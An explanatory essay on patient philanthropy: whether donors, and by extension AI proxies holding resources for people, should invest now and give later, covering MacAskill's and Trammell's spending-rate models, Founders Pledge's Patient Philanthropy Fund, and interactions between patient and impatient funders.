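# When to stop investing and start spending: patient philanthropy and AI agents that hold resources for people

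## The choice between spending and investing

Patient philanthropy is the view that a donor who cares equally about people whenever they live should often invest for a long period and give later. Money invested in the stock market has usually grown, so donors who waited have usually had more to give. But the larger sum may not do more good, because while the donor waits, the price of doing good may rise, a war or a lawsuit may destroy the fund, or the people who run it may come to have different goals for it. Much of the argument over patient philanthropy is about how large these effects are.

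The same question arises for an AI proxy, an AI system that holds and grows resources for people who may decide later how to use them. Interest in such systems comes partly from the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly the idea that people with capable AI of their own could keep their present share of influence over the future. A proxy that reinvests forever does nothing for the people behind it, so someone has to decide when it should begin conversion, which means spending accumulated resources on things valued for their own sake.

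A donor with a sum of money can spend all of it this year, invest all of it, or spend part and invest the rest. In *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill adds a fourth option, borrowing. He asks why people find it strange to take out a cheap loan and give even more now, if the present really is the best time to give. The spending rate, s, is the share of a fund that its holder spends in a year. MacAskill's example of a large donor is Good Ventures, a foundation with potential assets of $11 billion that was giving away a little over $200 million a year, a spending rate of about 2%.

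The return, r, is the yearly growth of invested money after inflation. Cost growth, g, is the yearly rise in what it costs to do a fixed amount of good. One source of cost growth is that poor people get richer. In the toy model of *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, recipients consume an amount y each year and their wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% increase in consumption adds as much wellbeing for a poor person as for a rich one. A small gift G then does about G/y of good. If y grows at the rate g, next year's donor must give (1 + g) times as much to do the same good.

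Costs also rise because earlier donors take the cheapest opportunities. Eradicating smallpox cost $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, which MacAskill puts at $27 a life. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the most good per dollar, lists four programmes in *Our Top Charities* (2025) that cost between $3,500 and $5,500 per life saved. This comparison overstates the trend, since MacAskill chose smallpox as an exceptional case. Knowledge can also lower costs. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), introducing a podcast interview on patient philanthropy, point out that a donor two hundred years ago could not have known that bed nets would prevent malaria, so g can be negative for a time. The net return, R = r − g, is the return minus cost growth, and it measures how fast a fund's power to do good grows.

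The discount rate, δ, is how much less a planner values a benefit for each year it is delayed. Part of it may be pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. MacAskill, like most moral philosophers, rejects that part. In his example, leaving a bomb in a wood that will kill a child is just as wrong if the fuse lasts a hundred years as if it lasts a week. The rest of δ accounts for risk, including the chance each year that the fund is lost. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year for the risk of human extinction, but a fund can also be lost in many less catastrophic ways.

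A patient funder has little or no pure time preference. The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where a given sum does the most good. Of the 377 who answered the question on time preference, 44% reported a rate of zero and 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more. Patience is therefore far from universal, even in a group unusually interested in the subject.

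### The one-year test

A donor can decide one year at a time, waiting another year only if the expected gain in good done exceeds the expected loss from waiting. The legal blog post *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives the simplest case. A donor has $100 million, and $100 buys one person a year free of symptoms. She can treat a million people now, or invest the money at a real return of 3% and treat 1,030,000 next year.

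That case has no cost growth and no risk. With both, and with p for the yearly chance of losing the fund, the good she can expect to do next year, as a multiple of what she can do this year, is

(1 + r)(1 − p) / (1 + g).

Waiting is better than spending now when this is above 1, which for small rates is roughly when r − g > p. A donor with a pure time preference adds it to p, and the condition becomes R > δ.

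The *Investing to give report* (2020) from Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises its members on giving, applies the same calculation to a ten-year period. It multiplies the financial return, the chance that the money still goes to good uses, and the change in what a dollar can achieve. For a donor with $1 million who wants the greatest long-term impact, the report estimates a 70% chance that investing for ten years does more good than giving now. On average, investing does nine times as much good, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times. The 70% comes mostly from stock market growth, while the ninefold average comes largely from a smaller chance that researchers discover far better things to fund. The inputs were historical trends and an expert survey, which the report says to treat with caution.

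If r, g and δ never change, a donor who has reason to wait this year has the same reason every year, and she never spends anything. The donor with the $100 million could treat four million people after a little less than fifty years, but by the same logic she should then keep waiting. Founders Pledge suggests that this could change if returns fall, learning slows, or an extraordinary opportunity turns up. A very large donor also has a reason to spread her spending out, because she would run out of good uses for the money if she spent it all in one year. In Trammell's basic model, the best plan is to spend a constant share of the fund each year, though no best plan exists when the planner is patient enough.

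The test can also mislead in the other direction, by looking only one year ahead. MacAskill supposes that the best opportunity today is worth 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one worth 2 appears, and otherwise the best on offer loses 20% of its value. One year of waiting is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92 on average, so a donor who compared only this year and next would give at once. But the chance that the better opportunity appears within seven years is 52%, and 0.52 × 2 = 1.04. A donor who waits for it, a strategy MacAskill calls "watch then pounce", does better on average, even if her money is worth nothing when the opportunity doesn't appear in that time. His example leaves out any chance of losing the fund, and the gain at seven years is small. Still, a donor can give invested money later but cannot take back a gift, so the expected gain from waiting has to include the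 value of keeping that choice.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a donor has $1 million and can save a life for $5,000, which is within GiveWell's range. If she spends the money now, she saves 200 lives. If she invests it at 5% a year for 50 years, it grows to about $11.5 million, but the cost of saving a life, rising 3% a year, reaches about $21,900. She then saves about 523 lives, 2.6 times as many, with more than eleven times the money.

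If she also has a 2% chance each year of losing the fund, it has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. The expected number of lives saved then falls to about 190, slightly fewer than if she spent the money now. Nearly two times in three the fund saves nobody, and otherwise it saves 523 people.

The one-year test gives the same answer without the long calculation. After a year she has $1.05 million and saving a life costs $5,150, so she can save 203.9 people instead of the 200 she could save now. A 2% chance of loss lowers the expected number to about 199.8. She breaks even at a yearly chance of loss of about 1.9%.

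Small changes in the inputs reverse the answer. If the chance of loss falls from 2% to 1%, the expected figure after 50 years is about 317. If the chance of loss stays at 2% but costs rise 4% a year instead of 3%, it is about 118. Few donors can predict either rate to within a percentage point over 50 years, which is why much of the literature on patient philanthropy is about evidence on returns, costs and the survival of funds.

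### When to spend and when the benefits come

Whether to spend or invest is a separate question from whether to aim at near or distant benefits, though people often confuse the two. A donor can spend today on bed nets, which help people this year, or on defences against engineered pandemics, which she may value mainly because they protect people not yet born. She can also invest for decades and then spend on near benefits. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be spent in full only after 200 years. In 1990, Boston received about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2.3 million for charitable causes of the day.

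Founders Pledge ran its ten-year comparison separately for donors with different aims. For donors who want to help the current generation, the average gain from investing was 2.1 times, with a 50% chance that investing does better than spending now. For donors who want to reduce animal suffering, the average gain was 4.2 times, with a 60% chance. So a donor with no interest in the far future may still have a case for waiting. A patient donor may also have reason to spend now. The donor in the worked example counts a life in 50 years the same as a life today, but with a 2% chance of loss she should still spend now.

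Some gifts are themselves investments. MacAskill's example is Giving What We Can, an organisation he co-founded, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its own lowest estimate was that each dollar it received led to $6 for the charities it recommends. That figure comes from an interested party, but the example shows how a gift can put more money under the control of people who share the donor's aims. Such a gift is recorded as spending but works as reinvestment, so it is not yet conversion.

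People disagree about whether ordinary aid works the same way. GiveWell suggested in a 2011 blog post that the good a gift does may "earn interest" too, and studies of cash transfers to poor households have found returns of 30% to 39% a year, far above those of the stock market. MacAskill replies that those returns belong to the recipients, who have no reason to reinvest them in whatever does the most good. In his view, the benefits spread through the economy and grow about as fast as it does, at roughly 2.25% a year. He therefore treats the extra benefit as a fixed bonus that a later gift would also produce. His argument is weaker if that bonus is shrinking, as he concedes it may be, because a later gift would then do less good even if bed nets cost the same.

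### Where the question came from

Economists studied a version of this problem long before philanthropists did. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey opened *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* by asking how much of its income a nation should save. The nation is in the donor's position, and its future citizens are the beneficiaries. Few Cambridge economists of the 1930s found his mathematics convincing, according to *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (Gaspard, 2009), and the paper was forgotten for about thirty-five years, until economists returned to it in the 1960s.

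The economist Robin Hanson applied the question to charity in several blog posts. *Parable of the Multiplier Hole* compares compound interest to a hole in space that multiplies whatever people throw through it to strangers on the other side, and Hanson asks why so few people have imitated Franklin. In *If More Now, Less Later*, he drops his earlier condition that interest rates must be higher than growth rates. He argues that any positive return justifies waiting if needs will be as strong later as they are now. In the one-year test, this means setting both g and the risk of loss to zero. He grants that a donor who expects worthy recipients to run out soon has a good reason to give now.

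Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that most earlier discussion among effective altruists had concerned global poverty and delays of a decade or so, and he wanted a model that could handle centuries. His formal model in Trammell (2020), *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, lets the interest rate, the discount rate and the cost of doing good all vary over time. It also drops the one-year test's implicit assumption that the donor is the only funder. When other people fund the same causes and are less patient than she is, her choice of when to spend affects theirs.

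## The case for investing for decades or centuries

Most people would rather have a benefit now than later, so part of what the stock market pays investors is a reward for waiting. A patient funder earns that reward even though she doesn't mind waiting. Trammell bases his case for long-run investing on this point. Hanson reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, and the two disagree about exactly what the return has to exceed to justify waiting.

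In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell uses land to show how cheaply patient people can buy a say over the distant future, though he doesn't recommend it as the best long-term investment. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as the freehold, which is permanent ownership, so a buyer who leaves the first century to someone else can own the land from then on for about 10% of the freehold price. That is a discount of roughly 2.3% a year, after allowing for any growth in rents. If the pattern held for a second century, ownership from year 200 onwards would cost about 1%.

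He makes the same point with shares. The US stock market has returned over 7% a year for the past century, which doubles an investment about every ten years and multiplies it roughly a thousandfold in a hundred. In his view, any reason to spend now has to outweigh that factor. He concedes that this figure doesn't account for rising costs. If costs rose 5% a year, the investment would buy only about 6.6 times as much after a century.

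Trammell also has reasons for waiting that do not depend on the market. He expects later donors to know more, since development economics is only a few decades old and concern for farmed animals is newer still. He also compares the present to a person in need whom a donor passes in the street. This year is unlikely to be the best time to spend her money, just as that person is unlikely to be the one it could help most. The comparison is imperfect because a donor can send money almost anywhere today but can move it only forwards in time, and she may lose it before it is spent.

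### What the return has to exceed

Hanson's case for investing requires only a positive return, as long as needs stay as strong as they are now. One objection is that a gift today also helps its recipient in later years. Hanson replies in *If More Now, Less Later* that people face a similar choice with their own money. Someone who saves a dollar could have spent it on medicine or on learning a skill, which would also have helped her later. By saving it, she shows that she expects the investment to help her future self more. Hanson concludes that unless recipients save nothing and borrow as much as they can, they should expect a larger later benefit from a gift that the donor invests first.

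Many very poor people save almost nothing, and some borrow at interest rates far above what a donor can earn. Hanson accepts that a donor who wants to help such a person may do better to lend or give now. He replies that if there will be people in the same position later, the donor can still do more good by waiting to help them. This again assumes that need will be as great later. His argument also involves a much shorter wait than Trammell's, since he thinks a donor can wait until the end of her life. Waiting longer might be better still, but it brings more tax problems and makes it harder to control how others spend the money.

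Trammell's argument requires that investment returns partly compensate other people for their impatience. Suppose that shares return 7% a year, and that shareholders are getting richer, so that adding a fixed amount to their wellbeing costs 5% more each year. Leaving risk aside, the remaining 2% compensates them for their impatience. A donor who wanted to help these shareholders, and who valued their later wellbeing as much as their present wellbeing, would do 2% more good by investing for a year before giving. Her net return R therefore equals the shareholders' rate of impatience.

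On this view, a positive return is neither necessary nor sufficient for a patient donor to gain by waiting. If everyone were perfectly patient and shares returned 3% a year only because incomes were growing, costs would also rise 3% a year and a donor would gain nothing by waiting. If incomes were shrinking, so that costs fell 3% a year, and impatience added 2% to returns, shares would return −1%, but a patient donor would still gain 2% a year by waiting. The disagreement is therefore mostly about cost growth. Hanson now leaves it out of his condition but earlier tied it to economic growth, and Trammell infers it from how savers behave.

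The cost of helping the world's poorest people may rise faster than the cost of helping shareholders, at least for a time. Trammell argues that this cannot continue forever, because a donor could always switch to helping shareholders. But it may take a very long time before switching does more good than giving to the poorest today. If a dollar does a hundred times as much good for the poorest as for a shareholder, a fund that gains 2% a year on the cost of helping shareholders needs about 230 years to catch up. That gain comes from the part of the return that reflects people's impatience, and if that part is only 1%, the fund needs about 460 years. A figure of 1% is quite possible, since shares also pay people for bearing risk, and some people who look impatient may only doubt that a promised payment will arrive. A yearly chance of losing the fund as large as the gain would cancel it.

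### How much one fund should spend each year

The holder of a large fund, who has reason to spread her spending out, must also choose how much to spend each year. Let F be the size of the fund and c the amount spent in a year, both measured by how much good they would buy at today's costs. Trammell and many other economists assume that the value of a year's spending is isoelastic, which means that it has the form

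u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ln c when η = 1.

The value of one more dollar is then c^(−η), where the curvature η sets how fast that value falls as spending rises. If the funder doubles her spending in a given year, the value of the next dollar drops to 71% of its previous level when η = 0.5, to 50% when η = 1, and to 25% when η = 2.

The funder wants to maximize total discounted value, the integral of e^(−δt) u(c) over all future time. A dollar left invested for t years buys e^(Rt) times as much good as a dollar spent today, so she has to set aside only e^(−Rt) today for each unit of spending at time t. These amounts must add up to her fund, F.

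In the best plan, she cannot gain by moving a dollar from one date to another. A dollar that she spends at time t is worth e^(Rt) × e^(−δt) × c^(−η), and this must be the same at every date. It stays the same only if c grows at the constant rate (R − δ)/η. Putting that growth rate into the budget gives

F = c₀ / [R − (R − δ)/η],

where c₀ is spending at the start. The spending rate is c₀/F, so

s = R − (R − δ)/η = [δ + (η − 1)R] / η.

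A year later the funder faces the same problem with a different sum, so the same share is still best. Trammell gives this result for a household that pays for its own consumption, with r in place of R because his basic model has no cost growth. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* credits the original result to Ramsey and this way of writing it to Trammell.

With δ at 1%, which could be the yearly chance of losing the fund for someone with no pure time preference, the formula gives these spending rates:

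| Curvature | R = 2% | R = 5% | R = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 0% | −3% | −6% |
| η = 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| η = 2 | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |

With $10 million and R = 5%, a funder at η = 1 spends $100,000 in the first year. The fund's power to do good then grows 4% a year, and after a century her yearly spending does as much good as $5.5 million would today. At η = 2 she starts with $300,000, but the fund's power to do good grows only 2% a year, and after a century her yearly spending does as much good as $2.2 million would today. Yearly spending at η = 1 does more good than at η = 2 after about 55 years. Good Ventures was spending 2% a year, which would be the best rate if η were about 1.3.

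At η = 1 the return does not affect the spending rate, which equals δ whether R is 2% or 8%. A higher return makes each dollar saved go further, but it also leaves later years better funded, so an extra dollar in those years is worth less. At η = 1 these two effects cancel. When η is above 1 the second effect is larger, and a funder who expects higher returns should spend more now. High returns alone are therefore a weak argument for saving more. At η = 1, patient and impatient funders differ only in δ. Someone who faces the same 1% risk but also has a pure time preference of 5% a year should spend 6% of her fund each year instead of 1%.

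### The problem of never spending

At η = 0.5 and R = 5%, the formula gives a spending rate of −3%, which is impossible. Trammell states that when the rate is zero or below, there is no optimal schedule, because the funder can improve any plan by delaying it. If she delays all her spending by a year, the fund grows by 5%, so each payment is 5% larger, which at η = 0.5 makes it about 2.5% more valuable. Discounting for the delay takes off 1%, so the delayed plan is about 1.5% better. She can improve it again by delaying another year, and after a hundred such delays it is about 4.5 times better than the original. But if she always delays, she never helps anyone, which is worse than any of the plans she postponed.

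Some people use this puzzle to argue for discounting future wellbeing, because they think a society that gave the future equal weight would reinvest nearly all its income and never enjoy it. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, replies that generations who gave the future equal weight could never get trapped in endless saving, even if they tried to follow that principle and failed. He thinks the real difficulty is that nobody can foresee the end of the world. The spending formula gives him some support, since a funder with δ = 0, R = 5% and η = 2 should spend 2.5% a year, so perfect patience does not by itself lead to endless saving.

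Several changes to the assumptions make a best plan possible again. With η = 0.5 and R = 5%, a δ above 2.5% is enough, so a funder who thinks she has a 3% chance of losing the fund each year should spend 1% of it annually. An η of 1 or more also works as long as δ is above zero, because a year with no spending is then infinitely bad under the formula and the funder can never skip one. This second change is less reliable if other people fund the same cause, because a year without her money is then not a catastrophe.

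The return could also fall. If a fund starts with a billionth as much wealth as the rest of the world and grows three percentage points faster, it would match the rest of the world's wealth in about 690 years. Long before then, its holder would have trouble finding investments with such high returns. Trammell cites earlier economists who found that interest rates fall as patient people come to own more of the market.

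A known end date also removes the problem, although most of the spending still happens late. If the funder at η = 0.5 knew that her fund had to close after a hundred years, she would set aside about 2% of today's money for the first ten years and 27% for the last ten. A funder who has no best plan can still choose a good one, for example by fixing a date herself, though the model gives her no reason to prefer that date to a slightly later one.

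### A case built on poor people's incomes

*A simple case for patient philanthropy*, a 2025 forum post, applies the argument to cash gifts for poor people. Income at the top of the world's poorest tenth grew by 2.62% a year after inflation over the last 35 years, while global shares returned about 5.2% a year over the last 125 years. In the post's logarithmic model, the good that a small gift can do grows by about 2.5% for each year the donor invests it. The gift does about 3.5 times as much good after 50 years and about 12 times as much after 100. The gain keeps rising as long as the investment return (r) is above income growth (g), so this model also has no best date to give.

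A reader objected that the logarithm understates how much more money matters to poor people. It values going from £1,000 a year to £2,000 the same as going from £20,000 to £40,000, but the first seemed to him worth far more. The poster replied in the comments on *A simple case for patient philanthropy* that GiveWell sometimes uses η = 1.59, and that the model does have a best date to donate when η is above 1. Here η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value for a recipient, not the curvature of a fund's yearly spending.

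This change makes the case for waiting much weaker. At η = 1.59, the cost of doing a fixed amount of good rises about 1.59 times as fast as recipients' incomes, or roughly 4.2% a year. The net return on a small gift therefore falls from about 2.5% a year to about 1%, and a 1% yearly chance of losing the money cancels almost all of that. When η is about 2 or more, the cost rises faster than the invested gift grows, and the donor should give now even if she faces no risk.

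There is a best date to give because a growing gift eventually becomes large compared with the recipient's income. Each extra dollar then does less good, while the recipient's own growing income reduces what any gift could add. At the post's growth rates and η = 1.59, waiting stops helping when the gift reaches a little under a year's income for each recipient. A gift worth a tenth of a year's income today would reach that size in about 87 years and do about 1.5 times as much good as it would now. With logarithmic utility, the same wait gives about 6.6 times as much. A donor who can spread her money over more people can give each of them less, so her best date is later.

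The model covers only cash. Another reader pointed out that the best health programmes may run out of room for more money while a donor waits. The poster answered that GiveWell had three charities in 2015 that it rated at five to ten times as effective as cash, and seven in 2018 that it rated at five to fifteen times as effective. A three-year change is limited evidence about the next fifty years.

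### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* puts the idea into practice. It began in 2021 with $1 million to safeguard the long-term future of humanity, and Founders Pledge calls it an "emergency fund for humanity". The managers keep the money invested, initially in a low-fee index fund of global shares, until they find an exceptional opportunity, which they say may take years, decades or even centuries.

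Until such an opportunity appears, the managers plan to grant less than 1% of the fund each year, to gain experience in choosing grants. Founders Pledge lists grants of $2,000 in September 2023 for work on existential risks, $2,600 in August 2024 for UK policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology, and $5,393 in September 2025 for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The fund holds $3,249,320, so the most recent grant was about 0.17% of it. At η = 1, spending 0.17% a year would be best only if δ were also 0.17%, which is low for a fund that may have to last for centuries. But the formula assumes that spending is spread evenly, while the managers are saving nearly everything for a rare opportunity, much like MacAskill's donor who watches and then pounces.

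Trammell sits on the five-person committee that decides on grants. His view of COVID-19 suggests how rare such an opportunity might be. In March 2020, Wiblin and colleagues reported that he thought patient funders probably should not spend more because of the virus. He expected most of the damage to fall within a few years, and governments and less patient donors were already willing to pay. He wanted patient funders to wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to do more about crises like this one.

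The managers will consider a wider range of investments when the fund reaches $10 million. The fund is due to become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million, and until then Founders Pledge pays its running costs. The original plan also required at least $10 million at the ten-year point. At a 5% return with no new contributions, the fund would take about 23 years to reach $10 million and about 70 years to reach $100 million, so for now its growth depends mainly on new donors. The spending formula is also less useful to the managers while the fund is small, because the value of the next dollar depends on total spending on the same causes, and other funders spend far more.

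## Why less patient funders change the answer

Economists call something a public good when everyone who cares about it benefits, whoever pays. If one foundation pays to develop a vaccine, every other funder who wanted that vaccine benefits too. So a patient funder who shares a cause with less patient funders has to consider what they will do before deciding when to spend.

In the August 2024 version of *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, Trammell models two funders with fixed budgets who pay for the same good. They earn the same return and agree on how much good each year's total spending does, so they differ only in their discount rates. In the simplest versions of the model, the impatient funder pays for everything until his money runs out, and the patient funder starts paying only then.

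### A two-period example

Suppose a patient funder and an impatient funder each have $100 to spend over two periods. Money earns no interest, and the value of spending in each period is the logarithm of the two funders' combined spending in that period. The patient funder cares equally about both periods. The impatient funder gives the second period half as much weight as the first.

If each of them split their own $100 by personal taste, she would spend $50 in each period, and he would spend about $67 in the first and $33 in the second. The totals would be about $117 and $83. She wants a total of $100 in each period, so she moves $17 of her own money to the second. But he wants totals of $133 and $67, so he moves some of his money to the first period, and she responds by moving more of hers to the second. They stop when he spends all of his $100 in the first period and she spends all of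 hers in the second. He would still like more spent in the first period but has no money left to move.

The result is $100 in each period, which is the patient funder's ideal. She gets it because she holds half the money. If he had $150 and she had $50, he would spend $133 in the first period and $17 in the second, and she would spend her $50 in the second. The totals would be $133 and $67, his ideal. When his share is between a half and two thirds, the totals fall between the two ideals.

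### Polarisation

Trammell calls this pattern intertemporal polarisation. It resembles a result he credits to Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, who showed in 1986 that donors with only slightly different tastes tend to fund almost entirely separate projects. In Trammell's model, spending at different dates counts as funding separate projects.

Let F be the size of a fund and s the spending rate that its holder would choose as the only funder, with subscripts P for patient and I for impatient. The impatient funder's money runs out, and the patient funder begins to spend, at time

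T = ln(1 + k × F_I s_I / (F_P s_P)) / s_I.

If both funders commit to a full spending plan at the start, k = 1. If each can respond to the other as they go, k is smaller, and when η = 1 it equals e^(δ_P/δ_I − 1).

Suppose two funds of equal size have discount rates of 1% and 6%, η = 1, and the funders can respond to each other. The patient funder then spends nothing until T, about 21 years in. If she were alone, she would spend 1% of her fund in the first year.

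Even a tiny difference in patience produces this split. With discount rates of 1% and 1.1%, the patient funder spends nothing for about 63 years. Total spending hardly changes, though, because the impatient funder begins by spending about 1.1% of their combined money a year, and she would have chosen 1%. The difference mostly affects who pays. With rates of 1% and 6%, he begins by spending more than 4% of the combined money a year, which is much further from what she would choose.

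### Why the impatient gain by moving first

The impatient funder also gains from knowing that the patient funder will pay later. A three-year example shows why. Suppose the impatient funder has $100 and gives each year half the weight of the year before. The patient funder has $80 and cares equally about all three years, so she would ideally have their combined $180 spent at $60 a year.

If they commit to plans at the start, he spends $90 in the first year and $10 in the second, and she spends $35 in the second and $45 in the third. The totals are $90, $45 and $45. If they decide year by year instead, he spends all $100 in the first year, and she spends $40 of her $80 in each of the next two. The totals are then $100, $40 and $40. Under fixed plans, moving his last $10 to the first year would have reduced second-year spending by $10. When she can adjust, she spreads that reduction over the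 second and third years, and he cares less about the third. He is better off, but the totals are further from her ideal.

If two funders have equal funds and discount rates of 1% and 6%, the less patient funder's money lasts about 32 years when both commit to spending plans at the start, but only about 21 years when they can respond to each other. Total spending drops by more than half on the day that money runs out.

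In the three-year example, both funders would prefer yearly totals of $98, $43 and $39 to the $100, $40 and $40 they end up with. That requires him to keep $2 for the second year and her to spend more in that year than she would like. But once he has held the money back, she is tempted to split what remains evenly between the last two years, which would leave him slightly worse off than if he had spent all his money in the first year. If he expects that, he won't hold anything back.

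Trammell shows that if there is no final year, the funders can sustain any feasible outcome that both prefer to polarisation, because each can threaten to return to polarised spending if the other breaks the deal. A similar trade occurs in repeated games between players who differ in patience. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) cites a 1999 result by Lehrer and Pauzner in which patient players in effect subsidise impatient ones early on to support cooperation.

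The game without a final year therefore has many possible outcomes. Trammell treats polarisation as the baseline because it is the only one that matches what the funders would do if the game had a very distant end. That choice is reasonable for foundations that do not coordinate, but the case for it is weaker when two foundations talk regularly.

### When the patient funder should start

The impatient funder may not be able to spend as fast as he wants. A charity that depends on yearly donations, for example, may be unable to borrow against future ones. Trammell therefore also considers an impatient funder who spends a constant share of his fund, s_I, every year. The patient funder would like the two of them together to spend s_P of their combined money. She should start spending when his spending alone falls below that amount, which happens when

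F_P / (F_P + F_I) > 1 − s_P / s_I.

The patient funder waits until she is so rich that the other funders' spending alone is less than she thinks the group should spend. From then on, she adds just enough each year to make up the difference.

If the patient funder's spending rate is 1% a year and the less patient funder's is 6%, she waits until she holds about 83% of the combined money. Suppose each fund starts with $10 million and earns 5% a year, and costs don't rise. After about 27 years, her fund has grown to $38 million, while his has shrunk to $7.7 million because he spends more than he earns. He now spends about $460,000 a year, which is 1% of the combined money, so she starts spending.

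The table gives the number of years before she spends anything, again with rates of 1% and 6% and η = 1.

| Patient funder's share of the money at the start | Both commit to plans at the start | Each responds to the other | Impatient funder always spends 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 21 | 27 |
| 10% | 67 | 53 | 63 |
| 1% | 106 | 93 | 103 |

These dates depend on how quickly the impatient funder spends down his money and how small the patient funder's share is. The return on investment does not affect them, because it raises both funds by the same proportion. A patient funder with 1% of the money in her field would wait about a century under all three versions, and she would have to keep her fund safe for all that time.

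While the impatient fund is still much larger than the patient one, each dollar the patient funder holds gains about 5% a year in discounted value, which is the gap between the two funders' spending rates. The gain arises because the impatient funder will have left later years short of money. The investment return alone would not produce it, since a single funder at η = 1 who follows the best plan gains nothing by moving a dollar to a later date. At 5% a year, a dollar held for 50 years is worth about 12 times as much as a dollar spent now.

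For the same reason, laws that require funds to spend can greatly harm a small patient funder. Charitable foundations in the United States must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, and after 50 years a fund that does so has about 8% of what it would have had if it had spent nothing. Trammell proves that as the patient funder's share of the money approaches zero, the harm a spending minimum does to her approaches the harm of losing the whole fund. This holds even if the minimum is the rate she would have chosen as the sole funder. A limit on how fast the impatient funder can spend never harms him nearly that much.

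Trammell suggests that this could explain why American donors put money into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for future charitable giving, faster than they take it out. Critics say this practice withholds money from charity without justification. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the figures would look the same if donors took the tax deduction and never got round to choosing a charity.

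### Subsidising the impatient

The patient funder can also try to change how the impatient one spends. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell modelled a patient funder who can subsidise the impatient funder's future spending, and found that she often does best to invest everything until she can afford subsidies large enough to produce her ideal spending schedule.

A matching offer is a simple kind of subsidy. In the two-period example where he has $150 and she has $50, he gets his ideal split of $133 and $67. Suppose she instead promises to match each dollar he spends in the second period, and to spend nothing otherwise. His best choice is then to spend $100 in the first period and $50 in the second. She adds $50, so each period gets $100, which is her ideal. She needs only a quarter of the combined money to get this split, whereas without the match she would need half.

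The offer works only if he believes she would withhold her money. If he spent everything in the first period, she would want to spend her $50 in the second anyway. If he expects this, he can ignore the offer, so she needs a binding contract or a reputation for keeping her word. The scheme also leaves him worse off than he would be without it, which gives him a reason to look for a way around it.

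The 2024 paper leaves out subsidies and, unlike the 2020 one, uses a constant interest rate. Trammell's conclusions have also become more cautious. In 2020 he wrote that, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their money in most circumstances. In a 2021 draft, he reported that patient funders invest everything for long periods "across a variety of circumstances". In 2024 he limits complete polarisation to the simplest settings and says that patience "may motivate postponing one's philanthropy".

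### Where the assumptions matter

The patient funder waits because the impatient funder pays for work she would otherwise fund herself. This reason depends on the two sharing goals. If he funds bed nets and she cares only about preventing pandemics, his spending does not make hers less valuable, and she is in the same position as a single funder. Many real cases lie in between. Foundations in the same field often disagree about which projects are good, and a patient funder who thinks that most of the current money goes to weak projects has less reason to wait.

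Trammell argues that a patient funder doesn't have more reason than an impatient one to pay for schools or research now just because the benefits arrive over many years. She can also invest the money and pay for more of them later. If an education funder is indifferent between one school today and two in 20 years, a more patient funder will prefer the two. Trammell proves that polarisation still occurs under fairly broad conditions, which can also cover spending to prevent human extinction. But the proof applies only when both funders commit to plans at the start, and he did not work out the case where they can respond to each other.

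In the main model, each funder knows the other's preferences and can see what the other spends. In practice, an impatient funder may doubt that a fund that has spent nothing for 30 years will ever spend anything. He will then keep some of his money for later years instead of spending it early and expecting the patient funder to pay for those years, which helps her. The third column of figures in the table covers this case and that of a funder who cares only about his own giving, which economists call a warm glow.

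The patient funder may be the one who is mistaken, expecting others to spend down their money when they are saving it, and this error could be serious. Suppose patient funders in a field hold $200 million between them and impatient ones hold $20 million. At the rates above, the impatient funders spend $1.2 million a year, but the patient ideal is 1% of the total, or $2.2 million. The patient funders should therefore spend $1 million a year between them. If each assumes she is a small patient funder in an impatient field, none of them spends anything.

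For this reason Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues to apply the 1% rule to the assets of patient philanthropists as a whole, including the value of money that people have pledged but not yet earned. Before the interview came out in March 2020, he roughly estimated that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their assets a year. He thought this was a little high, though not far off if the present is an unusually important time. He would still have been happy for a new donor with $1 million to invest it, or to fund careful work to persuade other people to give.

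That estimate also depends on how many like-minded donors arrive later. There could be many if, for example, AI companies make a lot of their employees rich. Trammell considers a two-thirds chance that later donors bring in so much money that a patient fund adds almost nothing, which would cut the fund's expected value to about a third. He doubts that this alone would change the decision, because he thinks the gains from waiting are many times larger than the loss. That is convincing for a wait of a century. But over ten years the market might only double the money, and then a two-thirds chance of being redundant is enough to make spending now the better choice.

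## The case for spending now

Trammell and Hanson both compare a gift today with a larger gift later. Their critics object that the benefits of today's gift grow too. A family can invest the cash it receives, a child who goes to school may earn more as an adult, and a new supporter of a cause may give money too. If these benefits grow as fast as the market, the donor gains nothing by waiting.

### Investing on behalf of the poor

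Bouchard's *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that waiting only looks better because the donor takes credit for growth that the recipients could have had themselves. Suppose a donor has $10 billion. She can invest it in global shares at 7% a year and give poor people the proceeds in 2126, when the fund will hold $8.68 trillion. Or she can give them the $10 billion now. If they buy and hold the same shares, they and their heirs will also have $8.68 trillion in 2126, and they can sell shares earlier if they need to.

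Bouchard answers the objection that very poor people won't buy shares, because they need food, medicine and housing, by arguing that spending the money probably does them more good than investing it would. If they wouldn't want a foundation to take half their wealth and invest it for them for twenty years, a donor who invests on their behalf is being paternalistic. And if she believes that shares are best for them, she could give 10,000 people $1 million each, enough for them to invest most of it.

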